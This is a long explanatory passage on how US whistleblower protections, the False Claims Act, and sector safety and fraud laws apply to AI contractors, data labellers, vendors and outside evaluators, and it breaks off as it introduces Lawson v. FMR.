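# Whistleblower protection for contractors and data vendors in the AI industry

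## Who works on an AI system, and how a whistleblower law chooses whom to protect

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. Whistleblowers usually depend on the company they report for their income, so many countries forbid employers to punish them for reporting. Under a typical law, an employee who loses their job over a report can claim compensation or reinstatement. A few laws also pay the whistleblower. Much of the evidence that whistleblowing works comes from fraud cases. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites a finding that whistleblowers in other industries uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures are suggestive at best for the safety of AI models.

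Whistleblower laws developed around the relationship between employer and employee. But much of the work behind a large AI model is done by people who work for themselves or for a firm other than the developer. Whether a law protects them depends on their place in a chain of contracts and on how the statute defines a few terms.

### The chain of work behind a model

An AI developer, the company that trains a model and decides on its release, needs people to write sample answers, label images, grade a chatbot's replies and try to provoke harmful ones. It buys much of this work from data vendors. Silva's study for the Dutch research group SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, counted at least 30 vendors working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them. Silva relied on public documents, so the true total is probably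 higher.

Some vendors are outsourcing firms, such as Sama or TELUS Digital, which typically employ or contract staff to serve a client. Others are crowdwork platforms, such as Mercor or Clickworker, which offer tasks to a large pool of remote freelancers. Platforms treat these workers as independent contractors and pay them by the task or project, often only if the client approves the result. Either kind of vendor may pass part of a job to a subcontractor, which may recruit its own freelancers. Outside evaluators, who are not part of this chain, test a developer's model for faults or dangerous abilities, sometimes without pay.

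Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the AI industry's work goes to outsiders. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which labelling services they used, according to Silva. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, but gave no count. Fortune (2025) reported that contract staff became the majority of the global workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2018. That majority includes cooks and drivers as well as people who rate AI answers.

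Figures for individual vendors give a better idea of the scale. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States, and beSpacific, a research blog, reports that it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week. Because these sources give the same number as a daily, a yearly and a weekly count, it is safest to treat it as an order of magnitude. According to a financial document that The Information obtained and that 茄子 (2026) summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million. About 91% of it came from companies that build AI models, and about two-thirds went to contractors.

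Larger figures count people who are available for work. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 independent contractors on Mechanical Turk, its crowdwork platform, and Scale AI, another vendor, claims more than 700,000 graduates. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), an Oxford Economics report that Scale AI commissioned, estimated 200,000 "earning opportunities" in the United States in 2024, after correcting for people who work on several platforms at once.

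How workers are employed matters as much to a whistleblower law as how many there are. In an undated statement, Google said that the overwhelming majority of its outside workforce were employees of vendors, and that independent contractors made up under 0.5% of everyone who works for it. A law that covered freelancers but not vendors' employees would therefore miss most of Google's outside staff. Nearly everyone who trains models through Mercor is an independent contractor, and would be protected only if the law also covered freelancers.

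Whether data labellers are really independent contractors is in dispute. A class action accuses Surge AI, a competitor of Scale AI, of deliberately misclassifying its labellers as contractors, and the law firm behind it made similar allegations about Scale AI in 2024, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025). If the plaintiffs win, some of these workers may gain the protection of laws that cover only employees. Until then, a worker who wants to report something has to guess whether a court would consider them an employee.

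### What each of them can see

Labellers and moderators look at the raw material. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, describe moderators who view up to 1,000 videos a shift, some showing murder and child abuse. Such workers would be among the first to notice illegal material in a training set, but they would rarely know whether the developer later removed it.

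The same people know how reliable the labels are. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 union survey of 160 US data workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. The union has an interest in such answers, and the survey did not measure faked labels. But it describes conditions in which workers would be tempted to guess and their colleagues would see them do it.

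Insecure data handling is visible mainly to a vendor's staff, who know who can open a client's files. Meta suspended its work with the vendor Mercor after an attack on Mercor's software supply chain in March 2026, according to 茄子. Testers and outside evaluators can detect misreported test results by comparing what they found with what the developer published. These testers include some crowdworkers. *Locating Risk* (2025), a paper on how task designers warn workers of distressing content, lists safety testing among the jobs that crowdworkers do.

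Workers far down the chain often don't know whose model they are working on. Platforms commonly give a project a nickname, withhold the client's name and require workers to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before they start, according to the online magazine Tech Policy Press. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language article on people who train AI models, describes a Mercor contractor, given the pseudonym Katya, whose managers spoke only of "the client". Someone like her could tell a regulator that a dataset contains illegal images, but not which developer had bought it.

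The six imaginary workers below stand at different points in the chain, and a reader can try any whistleblower law on them.

| Worker | Who pays them | What they might notice | How a report could cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freelance tester whom a US developer hires directly | The developer | The developer publishes a better test result than the tester recorded | The developer offers no further contract |
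| 2. Employee of an outside evaluator that has access to a model but no paid contract | The evaluator | The developer leaves a dangerous ability out of its public account | The developer withdraws the evaluator's access |
| 3. Employee of a US data vendor | The vendor | Clients' files sit on an open server | The vendor dismisses them |
| 4. US freelancer on a labelling platform | The platform, by the task | Other freelancers submit a chatbot's answers as their own judgement | The platform closes the account or sends no more tasks |
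| 5. Employee of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi | The outsourcing firm | A training set contains images of child abuse | The firm dismisses them, or the client ends the project |
| 6. Freelancer in the Philippines, two subcontracts away from the developer | A local subcontractor | A supervisor tells workers to invent labels | The work stops, without a reason |

### The parts of a whistleblower law

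Private-sector workers in the United States have no general federal whistleblower law. They rely on statutes for single industries or subjects, on state laws, and on court decisions that bar dismissals contrary to public policy. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal think tank LawAI, analyzes these protections and agrees with Ganz and Koch's guide on most of what a law has to settle.

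A law's personal scope determines whom it protects. Some statutes cover only "employees" and define the word to exclude independent contractors and volunteers, which leaves out workers 1, 4 and 6. Worker 2 is an employee of the evaluator, but the company with a motive to retaliate is the developer. LawAI considers such a limit inadvisable for AI because independent testers are well placed to discover new risks. Ganz and Koch would explicitly include contractors, consultants, former employees, job applicants and the staff of outside evaluators. They would also protect "persons", a term that in US law includes organisations, rather than "individuals". This change would matter to worker 2, whose whole organisation could lose its access over one report.

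The main argument against protecting a wide range of people is that it could expose secrets. If anyone who works on a model may disclose anything about it, a competitor can obtain trade secrets by hiring one person away, and a public warning about a dangerous ability may help others to copy it. LawAI accepts both points and proposes to keep the range of protected people wide but restrict where they may report, for instance to one government office equipped to handle reports securely. That meets most of the objection, provided the office exists and its staff understand the reports.

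Material scope determines what a person may report. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects reports that someone has broken a law or regulation. LawAI describes a case this would miss, in which a company releases a model even though internal tests show that it gives effective help with biological weapons once a user gets round its safeguards. If no rule forbids the release, the section does not protect an employee who warns the government. Illinois uses a broader standard, which also covers a good-faith report of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. A data worker could report child-abuse images under either standard, because the images are illegal. Invented labels may break no safety rule, and a labeller would struggle to show that they create a specific danger.

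Protection also depends on where the report goes. Nearly every law protects a report to some public authority, and many protect one to a manager. Reports to the press are much riskier. Ganz and Koch see no American precedent for protecting them, so they advise US legislators not to try. Google lets its outside workforce use the same helpline as its employees, anonymously if they choose, but a helpline gives a vendor's employee no legal claim if the vendor then dismisses them.

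Under the reasonable-belief standard, an informant can be wrong, as long as a person with similar expertise in the same position would have believed the same thing. This helps people who see only a fragment of the work, because the law judges a labeller's belief by what a labeller could know. Testers have a different problem, because finding faults is their job and an employer can argue that a tester who reported one was only doing that job. Ganz and Koch want statutes to protect such "duty speech" explicitly.

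A worker who has suffered harm must also connect it to the report. Under the "contributing factor" test, the worker must show that the report more likely than not played some part in the decision, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Under a stricter "but-for" test, the worker would have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the report, which is hard for someone with no access to the company's files. Ganz and Koch would add a presumption modeled on California's SB 497, which treats a dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

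Finally, the remedies for a successful claimant may include lost wages, legal fees or reinstatement. Ganz and Koch recommend double back pay and court orders that stop retaliation while a case is under way. Their AI-specific proposals deal with company shares and work visas. They cite self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The median respondent in the union survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Proposals about shares would not help that worker, and back pay would be very small.

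### Losing a contract

A dismissal has a date, a decision-maker and usually a stated reason, and a court can reverse it, but a freelancer can lose work without any such decision when tasks stop arriving. Katya's project halted two days after she began, and some days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had reported nothing, and work of this kind ordinarily stops this way. If she had complained on her first day, the work would have stopped in the same way, and she could hardly have shown that her complaint was the reason. Ganz and Koch list dismissal, punitive transfers, harassment and withheld promotions as forms of retaliation. The item on their list nearest to a freelancer's loss is "reduced duties or hours", but a platform that never promised any hours can deny having reduced them. Reinstatement means little to someone who never had a post, and a court can only estimate the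 back pay of someone who worked ten hours one week and forty the next.

The decision may also come from a company that has no contract with the worker. In 2024 Google ended its agreement with Appen, a vendor whose workers had been training the model now called Gemini. A year earlier, US workers on the project had organised and won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google cited efficiency and moved the work to other suppliers. Silva records that Appen, which had drawn about 30% of its revenue from Google, cut at least 100 direct employees, and that the number of freelancers who lost work is unknown. This does not prove retaliation. A client with several vendors can move its business for good or bad reasons, and workers cannot tell which from the move itself. A vendor that depends so heavily on one customer also has a motive to dismiss a troublesome employee before the customer complains.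 So worker 3, who has an ordinary job and an ordinary claim against an employer, may still be out of work because of a developer that the law does not cover.

### Agreements that weaken the right

Even a worker whom a law covers may have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that seems to cancel its protection. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but few people can predict whether a court would do so in their case, and that uncertainty is enough to deter them. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, who work with the labour-rights group Equidem, report that when the group sought interviews about working conditions, 75 of the 105 workers it approached in Colombia declined, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organisers blamed NDAs. Some of those workers may have had other reasons, and giving an interview to a campaign group differs from reporting to a regulator.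 Still, workers told the researchers that they were afraid to discuss their jobs even with their families, and people that frightened are unlikely to look for exceptions in a statute. Companies further up the supply chain can also press for secrecy. Amazon checks whether the employees of vendors in its cloud marketplace sign NDAs, but Silva found no sign that it checks their working conditions.

Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity from trade-secret liability to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. LawAI therefore wants whistleblower statutes to make their protections impossible to waive by agreement, as a federal law on securities fraud already does. Some state laws forbid only a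 "rule, regulation, or policy" against whistleblowing. LawAI doubts that this wording covers an individually signed NDA, which is the kind a freelancer is likely to be given.

Arbitration clauses take effect after the harm has happened. They send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and companies often combine them with a waiver of joint claims. One platform that Google used required workers to give up collective legal action, according to Silva. An engineer with half a million dollars at stake may still find a separate case worth bringing, but a labeller who has lost a few weeks of work at $15 an hour will have trouble finding a lawyer to take one. The securities-fraud law also voids arbitration agreements signed before the dispute arose, and Ganz and Koch would bar companies from requiring arbitration before a whistleblower can seek relief.

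### Protection and payment

All of these rules try to put a worker back where they stood before the report. Other laws pay for the information. In a reward programme, a government agency gives the informant a share of the penalty it collects. In a qui tam lawsuit, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of what the case recovers. Some statutes combine payment with a ban on retaliation, but the ban applies only where a working relationship has been damaged, while payment requires only useful information and a wrongdoer with money. In principle, payment could therefore reach worker 4, or even worker 6, who has no job to win back and no employer within reach of a US court.

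Reward programmes and qui tam suits, however, cover a narrower range of subjects. A reward is a share of a penalty, and an agency can collect a penalty only from someone who has broken a rule. The employee in LawAI's example, who warns that a model can help to build biological weapons when no law forbids its release, could claim protection under a standard like that of Illinois but would receive no money from a reward programme or a qui tam suit.

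## Lawsuits by insiders under the False Claims Act, from 1863 to now

The False Claims Act is the main American law that pays insiders to sue. It allows a private person, called a relator, to bring a qui tam suit on the federal government's behalf against a company that has cheated it. The relator does not have to be an employee of that company or any other. But the Act applies only where federal money is involved, so whether it helps people who work on AI depends on who buys the model and what the seller promised.

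### Why Congress passed it, weakened it and revived it

Congress passed the False Claims Act in March 1863, during the Civil War, because suppliers were selling the Union Army sick mules, faulty rifles and rotten food. The government had few people to investigate them, and the Justice Department did not yet exist. Under the original law, a supplier who cheated owed double the government's loss plus $2,000, and a private person who sued successfully kept half. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jacob Howard, described the idea as setting a rogue to catch a rogue, because he expected some of the people who sued to be accomplices in the fraud.

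By the 1940s the reward was attracting people who had uncovered nothing. Some copied a government indictment into a complaint and claimed a share. The Supreme Court allowed one such suit in January 1943, and in December Congress told courts to dismiss any case that relied on information the government already had. It also cut the share for the person suing to at most 10% if the government took over the case and 25% if it did not. The new rule stopped the copyists, but it could also bar insiders who had uncovered fraud themselves and warned the government before suing. In 1984 an appeals court threw out a Medicaid fraud suit by the state of Wisconsin because Wisconsin had already reported the fraud to federal officials, as it was obliged to do.

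Scandals over defence spending changed Congress's mind. In 1985 Congress raised damages to triple the government's loss for defence contracts, and a year later it did the same for all other false claims, according to notes to the U.S. Code. The 1986 amendments also guaranteed relators a minimum share, banned retaliation against employees and replaced the 1943 rule with a narrower one. A court must now normally dismiss a suit that repeats what a federal hearing, a federal report or the news media have already disclosed, but an "original source" of the information can still sue. To qualify, the relator must have given the government the information voluntarily, so anyone who plans to talk to a journalist would be wise to tell the government first.

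### How a case proceeds

The relator files the complaint under seal, so neither the public nor the defendant can see it. The relator also gives the government a copy and substantially all the important evidence they have. The seal lasts at least 60 days while the government investigates, and a judge can extend it for good reason. The wait may be much longer. A suit against the consulting firm Deloitte began in April 2025, according to the settlement agreement that the Justice Department (2026) signed, and was settled 16 months later.

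At the end of the seal period, the government chooses whether to intervene. If it does, its lawyers run the case and the relator stays on as a secondary party. If it declines, the relator may continue alone. The government can still step in later, and it can settle or end the case against the relator's wishes after a court hearing. Nobody else may bring a related suit on the same facts while the first is pending, a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* calls the first-to-file bar. If two data workers notice the same fraud, the one who files second may therefore get nothing.

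A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for every false claim. PolicyRisk, a reference site, puts the penalty in 2025 at $14,308 to $28,619 a claim. The relator receives 15 to 25% of the total if the government intervened and 25 to 30% if it did not, and the defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees. A court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for their part in it gets nothing. If the government has declined the case and the court finds the claim clearly frivolous, the relator may have to pay the defendant's legal fees.

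### A data vendor on a federal contract

Suppose a federal agency pays a data vendor $2 million to label satellite images. The contract requires trained people to label every image by hand. The vendor sends 20 monthly invoices of $100,000 and certifies on each that it met this requirement, but many of its freelancers paste in a chatbot's answers. The managers know and don't tell the agency. One freelancer saves the messages in which a manager tells the team to carry on, and finds a lawyer.

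If experts conclude that 40% of the labels are worthless, the government has lost $800,000. Triple damages come to $2.4 million, and penalties on 20 false invoices add between $286,160 and $572,380.

| How the case ends | What the vendor pays | What the freelancer receives |
|---|---|---|
| The government intervenes and wins | $2.69 million to $2.97 million | $403,000 to $743,000 |
| The government declines and the freelancer wins alone | $2.69 million to $2.97 million | $672,000 to $892,000 |
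| The government intervenes and settles for double its loss | $1.6 million | $240,000 to $400,000 |

A settlement is the more realistic outcome. Deloitte's $21.5 million settlement was a little over double the $9.995 million in restitution it included (Belk, Caffera and Maloney, 2026, *DEI programs face continuing FCA scrutiny after Deloitte settlement*). Even the smallest award in the table is more than ten years' pay for the median worker in the Communications Workers of America survey. But $800,000 is a small loss for a federal fraud case, so the government might not want to spend its time on it, and neither might a lawyer who is paid only out of the winnings.

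### Who can sue, and who is protected

The Act gives the right to sue to "a person", who need not be an employee or an American and can be an organisation. The relator against Deloitte was the American Alliance for Equal Rights, a Texas non-profit group that opposes racial preferences. According to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Deloitte's Recent $21.5M Settlement Signals Expanding DEI Enforcement by the DOJ*, the group relied on "Member A", a former senior employee who gave it internal documents. The group received $4.3 million and Member A stayed anonymous. A union or a labour-rights organisation could try the same arrangement on behalf of data workers who are afraid to give their names.

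In principle, even a freelancer in the Philippines who is two subcontracts away from the developer could be a relator. But courts expect a fraud complaint to give particulars, and such a person usually knows little about the top of the contracting chain. A labeller who knows the project only by its nickname cannot tell whether a federal agency is paying for it or what the vendor certified. The freelancer in the example had unusually good evidence.

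The Act's separate protection from retaliation, added in 1986, covered only employees until Congress extended it in 2009 to any "employee, contractor, or agent". It applies to people who help a qui tam case or make "other efforts to stop" a violation of the Act. Someone who loses work for that reason can claim reinstatement, double back pay with interest, other losses and legal fees, and has three years to sue. This is much wider than the laws that protect only employees. A freelancer could use it if a labelling platform closed their account for reporting fake labels on a federal contract. However, the clause still describes retaliation as affecting "the terms and conditions of employment", which fits awkwardly for a person with no promised hours. The money would also be modest. For the same median worker, double back pay for six months without work would equal one year's earnings, less than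 a tenth of the smallest award in the example.

A worker on someone else's project can lose on both counts, as Brook Jackson did in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in November 2026. Jackson worked for Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Over about two weeks, she repeatedly told supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, then contacted the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia dismissed her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit".

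Jackson's qui tam suit alleged that Pfizer had used unreliable data to obtain approval, which led to government purchases. The government first declined to join the suit, then intervened to end it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden the FDA with requests for evidence. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of both the qui tam claims and her retaliation claim. The trial court had rejected the retaliation claim because she had not adequately alleged that she did something the Act protects or that Ventavia knew about it.

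The government may well have been right about the vaccine claims. Even so, a tester at an AI evaluation company could easily end up in Jackson's position by complaining about how tests were run without mentioning a false bill to the government. The tester would be safer saying in writing that they suspected fraud on a federal contract, but few people get this advice before they first complain to a manager.

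### What the Act misses

Three main requirements limit the Act. First, the company must have made a false claim for government money. Second, it must have done so knowingly. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *False Claims Act* (2020) count deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so the relator need not prove a specific intent to defraud. Third, the falsehood must be material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government pays in full although it knows that a company has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The satellite-image case would be much weaker if the agency's own staff had known about the chatbot and kept paying.

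A "claim" under the False Claims Act can be a request for payment sent to the government or to a contractor that is spending federal money on the government's behalf. A data vendor that sells bad labels to a developer could therefore be liable if the developer is using them to fill a federal order.

If only private customers pay for the model in LawAI's biological-weapons example, the company makes no claim on the government, so an employee cannot bring a qui tam suit, however great the danger or dishonest the company's public statements. If a federal agency also buys access, and the company falsely certifies that the model passed the safety tests in the contract, the employee may have a case. The employee has no case if the company tells the agency the truth and the agency buys anyway.

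Even in a strong case, the penalty would not reflect the danger, because damages depend on what the government lost as a buyer. An agency that got decent document summaries from the model might have lost very little. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue would hardly notice triple damages on a small contract, although it might care more about the publicity.

The nearest existing parallel is computer security. Federal contracts often require suppliers to protect data, and the Justice Department uses the Act against contractors that knowingly fail to do so. Mondaq's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory* describes whistleblowers' help in these cases and warns companies to take internal complaints seriously. An employee of a US data vendor who finds clients' files on an open server could sue under the Act if one of the clients was a federal agency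 and its contract required better security. The employee would have no claim under the Act if all the clients were private AI developers.

### Recoveries, and the diversity settlements of 2026

Settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, a record, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that. Relators filed 1,297 new qui tam suits that year, up from 980 the year before. The pace has continued, with more than 780 filed by April, about halfway through the next fiscal year, according to a government count cited in Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

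The government has not collected all of this. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments under appeal, among them one of $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review* puts relators' awards at a little over $330 million, which is only about 6% of the qui tam total. The judgments under appeal probably help explain the low share. Health care supplied more than $5.7 billion of the year's $6.8 billion. Hospitals and drug companies send the government huge numbers of bills, but AI developers' customers are mostly private. The record is therefore strong evidence that paid insiders expose billing fraud, but much weaker evidence about whether they would expose a dangerous model.

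A group of settlements in 2026 is more relevant because the companies were accused of breaking a policy condition in their contracts rather than overcharging for goods. Most federal contractors must certify that they do not discriminate by race or sex. In 2025 the Trump administration began using the Act against companies whose diversity programmes, in its view, broke that promise. IBM settled first, in April 2026. Deloitte settled in August over certifications going back to 2017, according to the Justice Department's *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations* (2026). Deloitte denies the allegations.

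In November the defence contractor Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $29.5 million to settle discrimination claims (Olson, 2026, *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5 million to settle discrimination claims*). Of this, $22 million settled the claims about its contracts and $7.5 million went to more than 1,000 employees under a separate agreement. The claims concerned a bonus programme for the top 20% of staff. Lockheed Martin checked managers' nominations for unusual patterns of race and sex, and the government alleged that some managers were then pressured to add or remove people because of their race. Tim Booher, a former vice president whose complaints led to the case, receives $4.4 million. The company did not admit liability.

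Booher's award and the one in the Deloitte case were each 20% of what the company paid to resolve claims about its federal contracts, which is the middle of the range for awards when the government intervenes. Both cases started with a senior person who had seen how the company made decisions, which few data workers ever see.

The same method would work for AI safety if the government wrote the right conditions into its contracts. An agency could require a developer to certify that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities and reported the results accurately, and any insider who knew otherwise could sue without a new whistleblower law. There is some doubt about how far this method extends, because the companies settled before any court decided whether the alleged breaches were material or whether the diversity programmes were illegal. Civil rights groups say the administration is attacking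 long-established practices meant to prevent discrimination. Contractors and insiders also cannot be sure how a new administration will treat an old clause. It may read the clause more strictly than the administration that wrote it, or lose interest in enforcing it.

### The constitutional challenge

Some judges believe that Congress had no power to let private people bring these cases. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer, Florida Medical Associates, and several related companies in 2019. She alleged that they had sent false diagnosis codes to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to increase the payments they received. The government declined to take over the case. In 2024 the defendants argued that the qui tam provisions violated three clauses of the Constitution. Kathryn Mizelle, a federal district judge in Florida, accepted the first argument and dismissed the case.

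The Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers of the United States". Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer is someone who exercises significant authority under federal law and holds a continuing position. Mizelle thought relators met both tests because they enforce federal law in court, as some commissioners and special prosecutors do, and because the "office of relator" exists even when nobody fills it. Since nobody had appointed Zafirov, Mizelle concluded that she could not sue for the government. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) quotes Mizelle's objection to "unaccountable, unsworn, private actors" who wield executive power.

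Zafirov appealed, and the government joined her to defend the law. They argued that relators are private parties pursuing a private interest, that they have no significant government authority, and that their role ends with the case. They could also point out that early Congresses passed several qui tam laws and evidently saw no conflict with the newly adopted Constitution, though Mizelle had considered this history and found it insufficient.

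On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed Mizelle's decision. Judge Branch (2026), in *United States v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, relied on the last of the three replies. A relator serves for one case, is paid once and only if the case succeeds, and has duties that no successor can take over. Branch compared relators to a surgeon whom the government paid for each pension applicant he examined, and whom an 1879 ruling found not to be an officer. The defendants instead compared them to the independent counsel, a prosecutor whom the Supreme Court treated as an officer in 1988 although the job was temporary. But an independent counsel drew a public salary, and when one resigned another continued the work.

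Four other appeals courts had already upheld the qui tam provisions under the Appointments Clause. Branch did not rule on the two remaining arguments, which went back to the district court. One is that the president cannot "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed without enough control over relators. The other is that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. Jackson's case helps the government here because it shows that the government can end even a suit it refused to join. That power makes qui tam suits precarious for insiders, but it also makes them easier to defend as constitutional.

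The defendants had until 30 November 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Court may take up the question through this case or another. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Justice Thomas wrote in 2023 that qui tam suits inhabit a "constitutional twilight zone", and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the matter. Appeals pending elsewhere, including one from Janssen, raise the same objections, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

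If the Supreme Court struck down the qui tam provisions, the government could still sue under the Act, and the ban on retaliation would probably survive because it also protects people who try to stop fraud without filing a suit. Agency reward programmes would also be safer, since the agency brings the case and the informant only supplies information. A new qui tam law written for AI would face the same constitutional objection.

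## How US safety and fraud laws came to cover contractors' staff, 1978 to 2026

Congress has banned retaliation against whistleblowers one industry at a time, often after a disaster or fraud in which outside firms were involved. These bans avoid the constitutional doubts about qui tam suits, because a worker who claims lost wages is suing on their own behalf. Many of the bans explicitly cover retaliation by contractors and subcontractors. None was written for AI, so people who work on AI models can use them only where their work involves a regulated industry, a public company or a federal contract.

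### Nuclear plants, airlines and trucks

In 1978 Congress added a whistleblower clause, now known as section 211, to the Energy Reorganization Act. It forbids employers in the nuclear industry to punish an employee for reporting a breach of nuclear safety law. The definition of "employer" includes companies that hold or are seeking a nuclear licence, and "a contractor or subcontractor of such a licensee or applicant".

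The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a practical reason to want contractors covered. Utilities held the licences, but construction firms and their subcontractors built the plants. The commission could not check every weld, so it relied heavily on quality-control inspectors, many of whom worked for those same firms. A ban that applied only to utilities would have left contractors free to dismiss workers who found defects. In 1978 the commission was also in a dispute with Union Electric, which was building the Callaway plant in Missouri, over whether it could investigate a contractor's dismissal of a construction worker who had reported defects.

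Courts then disagreed about inspectors who reported problems only to their own managers. In 1984 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that section 211 protected such reports by an inspector who worked for a ventilation contractor in Washington State. That year the Fifth Circuit ruled against an inspector at Brown & Root, which was building the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, because he had not gone to the authorities. Congress settled the matter in 1992 by explicitly protecting reports to an employer. AI testers would need the same rule, since they normally report a fault first to whoever assigned the test.

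The aviation law, known as AIR21, followed in 2000 and originally applied to any "air carrier or contractor or subcontractor of an air carrier". The 1996 crash of ValuJet flight 592, which killed 110 people, shows why protecting only an airline's own staff would not be enough. SabreTech, an outside maintenance firm, had packed old oxygen generators for shipment without the required safety caps, although its paperwork said the caps were on. The generators started a fire in the hold. SabreTech's mechanics were in a much better position than ValuJet's employees to know that the paperwork was false.

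AIR21 defines a contractor as one that performs "safety-sensitive functions", which excludes caterers and most office suppliers. In 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress extended the law to aircraft manufacturers and their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A US data vendor that labels pictures of cracks for an aircraft maker's inspection software might now be covered, though it could argue that labelling is too remote from building an aircraft to be safety-sensitive. Legislators who used the same wording in an AI law would have to decide whether data labelling is a safety-sensitive function.

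Section 211 and AIR21 protect employees, so they cover a contractor's staff but usually not a self-employed person. The trucking law of 1982 goes further by defining "employee" to include an independent contractor who is personally driving a commercial vehicle. Congress presumably included these drivers because a truck with bad brakes is equally dangerous whoever employs the driver. The same argument applies to a freelancer who tests a model for dangerous abilities, and the trucking law shows that Congress can protect freelancers for one purpose without making them employees for all purposes.

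An AI law could copy only part of these statutes. Nuclear and aviation workers mostly report breaches of detailed federal safety rules, and regulators already exist to receive their reports. A worker who believes a chatbot is unsafe often has no comparable rule to cite.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the subsidiaries

The energy company Enron hid its debts from investors until it collapsed in December 2001. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts and then shredded documents about them. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 806 applies to companies that have securities registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file reports with it, which in practice means public companies. It bars these companies, and "any officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent of such company", from retaliating against "an employee" who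 reports suspected fraud.

The report must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or another federal offence of fraud against shareholders. It may go to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can take the case to federal court if the department reaches no final decision within 180 days of the complaint. The contributing-factor test applies, and the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that the employee need not prove that the employer had a retaliatory motive.

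In its first years, the law failed to protect many people who worked for subsidiaries of public companies. Large corporations do much of their business through subsidiaries, which seldom have their own registered securities. Labor Department judges dismissed a number of complaints because the employer was a subsidiary and had not acted as the parent's "agent" in firing the complainant. Federal courts did the same. In 2007, one in Michigan rejected a claim by an employee of DaimlerChrysler's American subsidiary because the German parent, not the subsidiary, had registered shares.

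This was a poor result for a law about accounting fraud, because a parent company's accounts are built largely from its subsidiaries' accounts. In 2010 Congress amended section 806 to cover any subsidiary or affiliate whose finances appear in the parent's consolidated statements. A year later, the Labor Department's review board ruled that the amendment had only clarified what the law already meant, so employees with older cases could also rely on it.

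Under the amendment, an AI engineer at a research subsidiary of a public company such as Alphabet or Microsoft does not have to prove that the subsidiary was the parent's agent. The amendment did nothing for employees of an independent data vendor, whose finances are not included in another company's accounts. They have to rely on the word "contractor" in the statute, and in 2010 it was uncertain whether that word covered them.

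### Lawson v. FMR

Section 806 bars contractors from retaliating against an employee, but it does not say whose employee. It could protect the contractor's own staff, or only the staff of the public company. The Supreme Court chose between these readings in March 2014, in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*.

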